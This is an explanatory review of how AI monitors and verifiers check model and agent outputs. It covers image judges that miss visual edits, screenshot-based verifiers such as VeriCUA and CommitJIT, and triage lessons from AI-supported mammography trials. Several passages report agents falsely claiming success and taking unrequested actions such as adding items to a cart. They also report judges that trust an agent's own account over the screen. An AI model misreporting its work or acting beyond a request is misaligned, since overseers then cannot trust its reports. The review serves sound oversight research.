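Most of these nine judges are old by late-2026 standards. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which Khanbayov and Kurban audited in August, was the most recent and had the highest average on both measures. This fits the idea that better vision makes a monitor more responsive to edits, but one model is not enough to show a trend.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. The models see pictures of a simulated agent in a small grid performing tasks such as opening doors or avoiding hazards. The researchers paired each successful run with a failure, which they produced by changing one thing in the world and replaying the same actions. A judge passes only if it accepts the success and rejects the failure.

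On 432 such pairs, GPT-5.4 passed 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 9%. Random yes-or-no answers would pass 25%. Claude scored below that because it rejected most runs, successful or not. In a smaller test, it rejected 92% of the failures but accepted only 25% of the successes.

Difficulty reading the pictures was a large part of the problem. On 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 passed 47% with pictures and 77% with a written description of the same states. The study also shows that consistency is a poor measure of quality. In another set of runs, GPT-5.4 gave identical verdicts whether it received the frames as separate images or as one combined picture, but it accepted only 6% of the successful runs.

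More recent models still miss edits when they answer questions themselves. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses 452 images from which an essential part of an object has been removed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly answered that the part was not visible for 54% of the images, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 70%. Both models then received a report that the part had not been found. Claude kept 84.5% of its wrong answers and Gemini kept 80.9%, even though both still had access to the image.

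Models weigh an image against what they expect to see. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested models on images that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Ten of eleven open models were more likely to answer from the image when it was clear and the expectation was weak. Degrading the image also weakened its influence on the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

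Several of the open models shrink every image before reading it, which removed most of the blur added to the full-size version. Shrinking could also make a small edit to a chart disappear, so testers should check that the edit is still legible at the size the monitor processes.

These newer results come from models answering questions or judging a simple grid world. They are a good reason to test a current model before using it as a monitor, but they cannot show how often it would miss errors in a radiology report or a chart reading.

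### An acceptance test for a monitor

The following test combines methods from these studies. Nobody has validated the whole procedure, so its results should supplement a trial on real errors.

1. **Fix the configuration.** Test the exact model, prompt, image size and flagging threshold that will be in use. In the grid-world study, GPT-4o accepted 28% of successful runs when the frames came as one combined picture and 78% when they came separately, though the prompts also differed slightly.
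2. **Build matched reports.** Collect outputs from the intended task that experts have confirmed as correct. For each, write a version with one plausible visual error, including omissions and invented findings. Make the false version more detailed in some pairs and less detailed in others, so that a preference for detail cannot pass for accuracy.
3. **Run the monitor without the image.** It should do no better than chance at telling the correct reports from the false ones. Khanbayov and Kurban found that text-only judges could initially spot almost every planted error in their map questions, because the wording gave the answer away. Fixing this reduced the set from 48 questions to 22.
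4. **Measure misses and false alarms on the original images.** Show the monitor one report at a time, as in real use, and include harmless paraphrases among the correct ones. Report the two rates separately.
5. **Edit the images.** Make each planted error true, keep the report unchanged and record whether the monitor changes its verdict. Repeat with a harmless re-encoding. People should confirm that they can see each edit.
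6. **Ask about the disputed detail directly.** Do this in a separate call, for both the original and the edited image, without showing the report.

Steps 4 and 5 provide the main results, and step 6 helps to explain a failure.

| Planted errors on original images | Verdict after the image edit | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly caught, few false alarms | Usually changes | The monitor uses the relevant detail | Begin a trial on real outputs |
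| Mostly caught, few false alarms | Seldom changes | It missed the edit, trusted its expectations or stayed on one side of the threshold | Inspect the edits and raw scores, and test unusual images |
| Often missed, but direct answers are right | Seldom changes | It follows the report over its own reading | Have it read the image before it sees the report |
| Often missed, and direct answers are wrong | Seldom changes | It cannot read the detail | Supply a better image or choose another model |
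| Mostly caught, many false alarms | Any result | It flags too readily | Adjust the threshold and repeat the test |

The developer should set the acceptable rates before running the test, and use enough cases to check them. If a monitor catches all of 22 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it misses 18 of 300, the observed rate is 6% and the true rate could be as high as about 9%, which would satisfy a limit of 10%. The VGS needs larger samples because it is a difference between two rates. Estimating it to within 0.1 takes nearly 900 cases, according to a cautious formula that Khanbayov and Kurban give.

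A monitor's average score can also hide a serious weakness on one kind of image. GPT-4o's VGS was 0.95 on the map questions and 0.27 on the charts, so a monitor that passes on one kind needs to be tested separately on others.

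## Checking agents that work from screenshots

A monitor that reads single images well may fail to check an agent, because a run can contain hundreds of screenshots and the mistake may show in only a few of them. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges on recordings of people using computers, with a median length of 121 steps. They had people record pairs of closely related tasks, then created failures by matching each recording with the other task's instruction. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, but the 115-step recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the result. The logo looks finished, so a judge has to compare its shape with the instruction to find the error. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a 195-step recording in which the person published notes that the instruction hadn't asked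 for.

The best judge on the harder part of the benchmark was GPT-5.5 with tools for choosing which screenshots to open. It missed 10% of the failures and rejected 28% of the good runs. When it received the whole recording in one request instead, it missed 19% and rejected 44%. But Qwen 3.6 27B did better when it received the whole recording at once than when it used the tools.

These recordings contain no message from an agent saying it has finished the task. Real runs usually include one, and the monitor has to check that claim. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 human-labelled agent runs. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent had declared success, and they relied more on the agent's written account than on the screen. On 284 hard runs, most of which the human annotators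 had disagreed about, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

### How the Universal Verifier searches a run

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research designed the Universal Verifier, which they described in April 2026, to examine every screenshot in a run on the web. It works in six steps:

1. A model writes separate criteria for success from the task alone, without access to the run.
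2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. The verifier keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots per criterion and prefers later ones when scores are tied.
3. A model examines the selected screenshots and writes down what they show about each criterion.
4. The verifier scores the criteria once from the agent's text and actions, and again with the visual evidence. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence.
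5. A separate pass looks for consequential actions that the user did not request.
6. The verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and records where any failure occurred.

The criteria caused many of the early errors. For a task that asked for a live music event and songs by its artists, a model added requirements for ticket information and web links. Other criteria penalised the same mistake twice. One agent, asked for the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The final design deducts points for the wrong choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. Better criteria alone produced about half of the improvement in agreement with human labels.

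Ranking screenshots separately for each criterion keeps evidence about one requirement from crowding out evidence about another. For example, if the task is to find a magazine's favourite face wash and buy it on Amazon, the early screenshots show the magazine and the later ones show Amazon. A verifier that kept only the last few screenshots could not check whether the agent chose the right product.

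A model that has the screenshots may use them to fill in support for a claim that the agent made without any basis. Scoring the run twice, first from the text alone and then with the screenshots, helps catch this. The first score shows what the agent's own record supports, and if the second score differs, the agent may have invented something. In the face-wash run, the screenshots also showed that the agent had miscopied the brand name Cardon as "Caron".

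Criteria written in advance cannot cover everything an agent might do wrong. One user asked an agent to compare delivery times for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent put the sensor in a shopping cart. The search for side effects is meant to catch actions like this.

The verifier reports a process score as well as its verdict on the outcome. The score is

process score = points earned ÷ points available,

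counted over the criteria that apply. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it cannot pass may earn full marks for process, although the user still has no product. All this checking is expensive. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65 model calls.

### Fewer misses, but many rejected good runs

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with the verifiers from WebVoyager and WebJudge on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. They also ran the two older verifiers with GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses.

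| Verifier and model | In-house set: failed runs accepted | In-house set: good runs rejected | Outside set: failed runs accepted | Outside set: good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

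The table only partly supports Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that their advantage comes from the design and not merely from a stronger model. Upgrading the model reduced WebVoyager's misses on the in-house set from 45% to 10%, closing most of the gap with the Universal Verifier's 1%. But the upgraded verifier also rejected nearly twice as many good runs as before. The new design's main benefit on this set was to lower misses further without that increase in rejections. On the outside set, the older verifiers still accepted more than a quarter of failed runs after the upgrade.

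The published rates imply that only 17 of the 106 outside runs were good. The Universal Verifier rejected 31% of these, or about five runs, and accepted roughly 12. It also accepted 8% of the failed runs, or roughly 7. More than a third of the runs it accepted had therefore failed, because there were far more failed runs than good ones.

The outside labels also include changes annotators made after seeing the verifier's verdict. In a separate analysis, the verifier rejected 62% of the runs annotators first judged successful and 35% of the runs they judged successful after seeing its reasoning. Its true false-alarm rate depends on how many of the changed labels were real corrections.

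An agent's reported performance can depend heavily on the verifier. On the WebVoyager benchmark, a small agent called Fara-7B had a success rate of 74.6% under the original verifier and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. If the Universal Verifier made errors at the same rates as on the in-house set, the true success rate would be about 55%.

A strict verifier is better suited to selecting training data than to checking results for a waiting user. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the Universal Verifier's process score to select runs for training a later agent. Rejecting a good run only wastes some data, while accepting a failed one teaches the agent a mistake. For a user waiting for a result, rejecting a third of the good runs would mean many unnecessary reviews or repeated tasks.

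### How VeriCUA gathers its own evidence

The Universal Verifier has to rely on the record of the agent's run. VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong published in October 2026, can also inspect the machine after the agent stops. It first checks which applications, folders and databases are available, then writes a list of requirements.

This differs from the Universal Verifier's rule of writing criteria from the task alone. Information about the machine, such as the folder where an application saves notes, helps a verifier find evidence. But a verifier that has already inspected the result might write requirements to fit it. To limit this risk, Sun and colleagues require every mandatory condition to follow from the user's instruction. If the task is to save a note, the note must exist and contain the requested text, but it need not be in a particular folder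 unless the user named one.

VeriCUA then chooses checks one at a time, depending on which requirements are still unresolved. It may enlarge part of a screenshot, take a new one, read a file or query a database. The software discards any finding that does not cite a check the software actually ran.

The software, not the model, also labels each piece of evidence as attested (an observation of the task's state) or asserted (the agent's own claim or intention). The label can depend on timing, so a screenshot taken before an action counts only as asserted evidence of whether the action worked.

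On a live machine, the verifier can confirm a requirement with one attested reading of stored data, but it needs two separate checks to refute one, because it may have missed an existing record by looking in the wrong place. The run fails if any mandatory requirement is refuted. If none is refuted but some remain unresolved, the verifier abstains.

For example, a user asked a phone agent to record one video. The agent recorded three clips and reported success. The two simpler verifiers in the study accepted the run, but VeriCUA refuted the claim by reading the phone's list of media files.

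*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar discipline to the verifier's own claims. For each claim, the verifier must give the location of its source, such as the field where a budgeting application stores a savings goal. The software retrieves the content and compares exact values mechanically. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited content. Unlike VeriCUA, this system counts unresolved criteria as unmet, so its final verdict does not distinguish a failed task from missing evidence.

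### Results on phones, desktops and scientific software

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on live machines in three benchmarks: AndroidWorld for phones, OSWorld for desktop computers and ScienceBoard for scientific software. Each benchmark's own checking program supplied the correct labels. They compared VeriCUA with a judge that received only the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once. All three systems used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The table counts VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections.

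| Benchmark | Verifier | Failed runs accepted | Good runs not accepted | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 30.3% | 100% | 78.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 15.2% | 100% | 82.4% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 27.9% | 25.0% | 100% | 73.4% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 21.9% | 100% | 75.9% |
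| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 24.8% | 40.0% | 100% | 71.6% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 27.5% | 100% | 76.9% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA accepted the fewest failed runs on every benchmark. The AndroidWorld figure of 7.7% depends on just three runs, and the paper's appendix gives it as 3 of 41, or 7.3%. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion across the three benchmarks.

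VeriCUA's accuracy on decided runs is less impressive than it looks, because it could leave difficult cases undecided while the other systems had to answer all of them. On ScienceBoard, it left about 50 of 169 runs undecided, and 7 of the 31 runs it accepted had failed. On OSWorld, it accepted fewer good runs than either of the simpler systems.

On AndroidWorld, access to stored data helped VeriCUA confirm that work was complete without leading it to accept more failed runs. When it could inspect only the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs and accepted 58% of the successful ones. When it could also inspect files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82% and accepted 88% of the successful ones. It accepted three failed runs in each version.

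The advantage is smaller when VeriCUA has only a recording. On the full *OSReward* set, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the hard runs, it scored 70.4% and the single call scored 57.0%, but a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%. VeriCUA used roughly 350,000 tokens (units of text and image data) on each of these runs. A more thorough search can find evidence that a single reading overlooks, but only if the recording captured it.

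### What lies outside the frame

A screenshot shows one part of one program at one moment. The record that matters may be in another tab, a closed mail folder or a file on disk. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, reports that its judge accepted failed runs when an action seemed to have worked but another window covered the true state. It also rejected successful runs when the agent had reached the right state and then minimised the window.

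*OpenComputer* (2026) compared a judge that could choose its screenshots with programs written to check each task. On 120 runs, the programs' verdicts matched human verdicts 113 times and the judge's matched 95 times. In *MobileGym* (2026), a judge made errors on 10.2% of 118 phone runs that were not obvious failures. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 left the overall error rate unchanged. This would be expected if missing evidence caused many of the errors, but the paper does not separate the causes.

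Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, expresses the problem as a proposition about partial observability. Let Y equal 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, let O be a single screenshot, and let S be the visible state of the program. If whatever determines success lies outside the frame, so that the screenshot provides no further evidence about it once S is known, then

I(Y; O | S) = 0,

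where I again measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For any verifier that uses only the screenshot, it follows that

P(accept and Y = 0 | S) = P(accept | S) × P(Y = 0 | S).

Suppose many runs end on the same screen, but in 20% of them the program never saved the record. A verifier that sees only this screen cannot tell which runs failed, however capable its model is. If it accepts half of the runs, one in five of those it accepts will have failed, so 10% of all the runs will be failures that it accepted. Without other evidence, it can avoid accepting failed runs only by accepting none.

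The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the screen holds no further clue. Real screens often contain one, such as a warning about unsaved changes, and an earlier screenshot may show what the last one doesn't. The proposition identifies cases in which a better image model cannot help, but it gives no estimate of how common they are.

Abrich looked for such cases in 120 recorded desktop runs, 57 of which had failed although the agent reported success. A small model with four billion parameters, given one screenshot per run, had an AUROC of 0.523, close to guessing. This is weak support for the proposition, because a small model may also miss visible errors. A version trained on pairs of first and last screenshots reached 0.79 on 160 runs in four applications it had not trained on. Abrich attributes the failures it still missed, about 45% of the total, to files, mail folders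 and settings that the screenshots did not show.

### Testing whether a change was saved

Abrich's remedy is CommitJIT, software that checks an agent at the steps where it changes data, such as submitting a form or sending a message. It leaves ordinary navigation unchecked, partly because false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks every step.

After the agent makes a change, CommitJIT first looks for the saved values or a confirmation on the resulting screen. If that isn't enough, it can reopen the record, read it in a separate session, or query the database if it has access. If the saved values don't match the expected ones, the agent can try to repair them up to twice. If CommitJIT still cannot confirm the result, it stops and asks a person.

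The main measure is the silent error rate, the share of all runs that the system reports as successful even though the task failed or the agent broke a rule. A verified completion is a run that the system correctly reports as successful. Each pair of percentages gives the result first without CommitJIT, then with it.

| Benchmark | Runs in each condition | Silent errors | Verified completions |
|---|---|---|---|
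| ERPBench (business records) | 16 | 31.3% → 0.0% | 68.8% → 81.3% |
| OS-Harm (desktop safety) | 20 | 35.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |
| HealthAdminBench, selected tasks | 52 | 61.5% → 1.9% | 38.5% → 11.5% |
| HealthAdminBench, all tasks | 135 | 32.6% → 17.8% | 6.7% → 3.7% |
| MedHarnessBench (clinical tasks) | 12 | 91.7% → 0.0% | 8.3% → 0.0% |

In another 44 runs in web applications, silent errors fell from 95.5% to 27.3%, but the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose only from 4.5% to 6.8%.

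Many silent errors disappeared because the software stopped instead of reporting success. It verified none of the 12 runs on MedHarnessBench because it could check that an agent had written a clinical note and saved an order, but not whether the clinical judgement behind them was right. Verified completions rose on only one benchmark in the table, ERPBench, and with 16 runs neither improvement was statistically significant.

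The source also warrants caution because Abrich is the founder and chief executive of the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services based on it.

Version 2 of the paper, from December 2026, also retracts one of the main results in version 1. Abrich had reported that when a program crashed partway through a batch of work, agents without CommitJIT saved a duplicate record in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with another, while agents with it saved no duplicates. But the agents without CommitJIT had received only the page's buttons, links and form fields, not its text, so they often could not see the record they had already saved.

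When Abrich repeated the test with the same page text in every condition, no agent saved a duplicate in any of the 32 runs. The remaining benefit was fewer model calls, 100 instead of 280. Several other details also changed, so the new test cannot show which change removed the difference. Still, the result suggests that designers should give the first reader better evidence before adding a second one to catch its mistakes.

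### The evidence a monitor needs

A monitor can inspect the machine only when screenshots are not enough. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a verifier called VAGEN that starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check. It first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, but not the agent's plans. If these are inconclusive, it opens earlier screenshots. If it still cannot decide, it runs commands or operates the live machine. To check whether an agent bought a book, for example, it can open the shop's order page, which takes far fewer steps than making the purchase.

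On desktop tasks, VAGEN agreed with human reviewers on 92.9% of one agent's runs and 93.4% of a weaker agent's. Calculated from the published figures, its rate of accepting failed runs was about 11% for the first agent and 5% for the second. The rates were about 24% and 11% for a judge that received the full action history and the last 15 screenshots.

VAGEN's accuracy on the first agent's runs, measured against the benchmark's own checking programs, was 83.1%. It fell to 80.5% when the verifier could not open earlier screenshots and to 78.5% when it could not use the live machine.

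The checking programs also make mistakes. They counted 55.9% of the first agent's runs as successes, while the human reviewers' labels imply about 65%. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of the 28 runs marked as failures that VeriCUA accepted on OSWorld were actually successes, and this gap makes their estimate more plausible.

A monitor needs the screenshots the agent worked from, a fresh look at the result, and access to the stored data. The screenshots are essential when the task is to find something out. An agent that misreports an improvement from a research paper changes no file or database, so the evidence is the page it read. In one run that Sun and colleagues describe, a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent recommended. Earlier screenshots can also show actions that leave no trace in the final state.

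A monitor that makes a fresh observation can open the tab or record that the agent never returned to. It can also check whether the result looks right, which may not be clear from a database. In the AndroidWorld tests, combining VeriCUA's checks of stored data with a pass that could view screenshots and image files raised agreement with the official labels to 87%. But new screenshots can also cause false alarms. When Abrich tested image-based checks over a compressed remote connection, the checks allowed no wrong saves in 105 runs but needlessly stopped 40 of those runs, often because something on the screen had shifted by a pixel or two.

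Comparing a website's database before and after an agent's run can reveal both an unsaved edit and an unrequested purchase. Awadallah and colleagues do this on websites they built themselves, using a model to check that the differences match the request and include nothing more. They found the resulting labels less noisy than the Universal Verifier's and, where possible, prefer to train on tasks that can be checked this way. The method requires access to the database, which an outside monitor of a public shop or bank will not have.

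A verifier must not alter the evidence it inspects. A separate system also called VeriCUA, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), learns to check a live interface but gets only one attempt at each final state. Sun and colleagues avoid this limit by giving their verifier read-only access and saving a copy of the machine when the agent stops, which they can restore in about fifteen seconds. A monitor without a saved copy or live access can still reject a run when a screenshot plainly contradicts the agent's report. If the screenshots don't show whether the program saved the work, the monitor should abstain, because the agent's closing message cannot establish whether it did.

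## Where to spend second readings

Thorough checks use a lot of resources, and in ordinary use most of the outputs they check are sound. Suppose one output in 200 is faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. Among 10,000 outputs, it catches 45 of the 50 faults and raises about 299 false alarms, so only 13% of its flags are correct.

The arithmetic is easier to extend in terms of odds:

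odds of a fault after a flag = odds before × (catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

Here the odds start at 1 to 199. A flag multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.03, or 30, which gives about 1 to 6.6. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also flags the output, the odds rise by another factor of 30, to about 4.5 to 1. The second monitor could instead read the outputs the first one cleared, which has the opposite effect.

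| Arrangement | Readings | Faults missed, of 50 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor reads everything | 10,000 | 5 | 299 | 13% |
| A second monitor must confirm each flag | 10,344 | 9 or 10 | 9 | 82% |
| A second monitor reads whatever the first cleared | 19,657 | 0 or 1 | 588 | 8% |

Confirming flags adds only 3% to the number of readings and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it discards four or five real faults. Rereading the cleared outputs nearly doubles the work and finds the same number of missed faults.

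These figures hold only if the monitors' errors are independent. If the second monitor repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 3%, about 90 false alarms remain, and only 31% of the confirmed flags are correct. A confirming check therefore works best when it uses different evidence, such as a saved file when the first monitor saw a screenshot.

### The MASAI trial

Screening programmes can also use a risk score to decide how many readings a case receives. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read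 those scoring 10. The table shows what the radiologists found among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

In this interim analysis, screen readings fell by 44%. The detected cancers were heavily concentrated among the high scores, but the table leaves out any cancers the radiologists missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same AI gave the top score to 87–90% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have been in the group that now gets a single reading, though many of them may have shown no visible sign at screening.

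Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the screening results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet in January 2026.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
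|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Allegretto's news report *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* overstates the result by calling it a reduction.

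The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within the follow-up period. Some would presumably have appeared at the next screen, and others might never have caused illness. Hernström and colleagues give some reason to think that many mattered, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and detection of the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ did not increase.

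### Why the trial cannot separate triage from detection support

MASAI changed several things at once. The AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and they could see the score as they read. If it was 8 or higher, they could also display the AI's marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI did not analyse the control group's mammograms.

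Removing a second radiologist would not normally increase detection, so the extra cancers probably came from the scores, marks and instructions. The trial cannot show how many cancers the programme missed by using one radiologist for most women, or whether two radiologists with AI marks would have found even more.

A Korean study, AI-STREAM, comes closer to testing detection support alone, because a single radiologist read each mammogram with or without AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the support raised detection by 13.8%, with no significant change in recalls. This suggests support can account for part of MASAI's 29% increase, but the programmes differed too much to subtract one figure from the other. The review advises against using its pooled estimate from MASAI, AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD, since the three trials addressed different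 questions.

Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms for later analysis. Running the AI on the control group's images would allow a comparison between women in the two groups who scored 10. Two radiologists read each of these women's mammograms, but only the radiologists in the AI group had the AI's information. At lower scores, the groups would still differ in both the number of radiologists and the information they had. Fully separating the effects of triage and detection support would require four groups: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone.

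MASAI's designers showed radiologists the risk scores to influence their readings. They hoped that knowing a case was low-risk would reduce false alarms and that knowing it was high-risk would reduce misses. False alarms did not rise overall, and radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk scores, so they were not simply obeying the AI. But when a score is wrongly low, the case loses a reader, and the remaining reader has been told it is low-risk. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance on the AI could grow over time. A developer of AI monitors could use a risk score to allocate readings but hide it from the second reader, though MASAI did not test this.

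A Spanish study went further and removed human readers from low-risk cases. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to the study's abstract, reproduced on cancer.fr, workload was 63.6% lower and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which failed the study's test for an acceptable increase. If the AI scores a visible cancer as low-risk, no radiologist can catch it at that screening.

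### AI as an additional reader

AI can also add a check after ordinary double reading, as in the last row of the first table. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes this workflow at four screening sites in Hungary. Two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and a third settled disagreements. If the decision was not to recall the patient but the AI flagged the case, another experienced radiologist reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked.

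*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement in Germany, with the same AI algorithm as MASAI. Cases with the top score went to the consensus meeting that already reviewed cases the radiologists found suspicious. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Setting | Women | Extra cases reviewed | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Reviews per extra cancer |
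|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, one-site pilot | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 | 66 |
| Hungary, four-site pilot | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 |
| Hungary, routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| Hungary, routine use with a stricter threshold (simulated) | 15,953 | 457 | 24 | 10 | 46 |
| Germany | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 | 86 |

The two Hungarian pilots overlap, so their totals cannot be added. In the second, three radiologists reviewed each flagged case, so it took more readings than the table shows.

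The AI read every mammogram and people looked only at those it flagged, so each extra cancer took far less human effort here than it took the Dutch second readers, who read about 1,200 mammograms for each one. The choice of cases matters, since the stricter threshold would have cut the Hungarian reviews by 61% and missed one of the eleven cancers.

The number of false alarms varied more than the number of extra cancers found. The Hungarian programme recalled 37 healthy women to find 11 extra cancers in routine use, while the German one recalled 139 to find 10. Reviewers' instructions probably affect this balance. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which a panel of senior readers reviewed the AI's extra flags and were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer.

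Neither the Hungarian nor the German results show whether the extra detections prevented interval cancers. All nine invasive cancers that only the German AI flagged belonged to a subtype with a relatively good prognosis. Kheiron Medical Technologies made the AI used in Hungary and employed some of the researchers on the Hungarian study.

The German study illustrates the danger of using the same score to withhold readings. The AI put 13 of the 115 detected cancers below its threshold, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Human readers found all 13 because they were still reading every mammogram.

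### When people read

If tiredness makes readers miss cancers, a programme might catch more of them by changing the order in which readers see cases. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 1,194,147 women at 46 English screening centres. The two readers normally work through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so they might both be tired when they reach the last few. In a randomly chosen half of the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order, so that at least one reader would see each mammogram while fresh.

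The readers' misses should then overlap less, so that they find more cancers between them and disagree more often. Neither happened.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

The trial was large enough for this negative result to be meaningful. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed it to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only about one per 2,500.

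The likely reason is that there was little fatigue to offset. According to NIHR Evidence, which summarises British health research, readers' detection rates did not fall over a batch, and readers recalled fewer women towards the end. Only 16 of the 46 centres had systems that hid the first reader's decision, which could also have weakened any effect.

The result is therefore not evidence against making readers' errors more independent in other ways. It comes from trained readers and batches of about 40 cases, so it may not hold for a person who reviews hundreds of mostly false flags from an AI monitor.

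### False alarms over many steps

A computer-using agent gives its monitor many chances to raise a false alarm in a single run. Suppose a monitor checks every step, wrongly flags each sound step with probability ε, and stops the run at the first flag. A sound run of T steps finishes only if the monitor clears all of them. If its errors are independent, this happens with probability (1 − ε)^T, so

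P(a sound run is stopped) = 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

If the monitor checks all 25 steps of a run with a 5% false-alarm rate per step, it stops 72% of sound runs at least once (1 − 0.95²⁵). If it checks only two irreversible actions, such as a payment and a sent message, it stops about 10% (1 − 0.95²). To reach 10% while checking all 25 steps, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% per step.

The number of sound runs the monitor stops also depends on whether its false alarms are independent. If an unfamiliar screen design confuses the monitor, it may flag every step of some runs and none of others. In the extreme case, all its false alarms fall in the same few runs, so it stops only 5% of sound runs. A developer therefore needs to measure false alarms per run as well as per step.

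Checking each flag a second time also reduces false stops. If an independent monitor with the same 5% false-flag rate must confirm a flag before the run stops, the rate per step falls to 0.25%, and the two monitors stop about 6% of sound 25-step runs. As with single outputs, however, the second monitor will overrule some correct flags.

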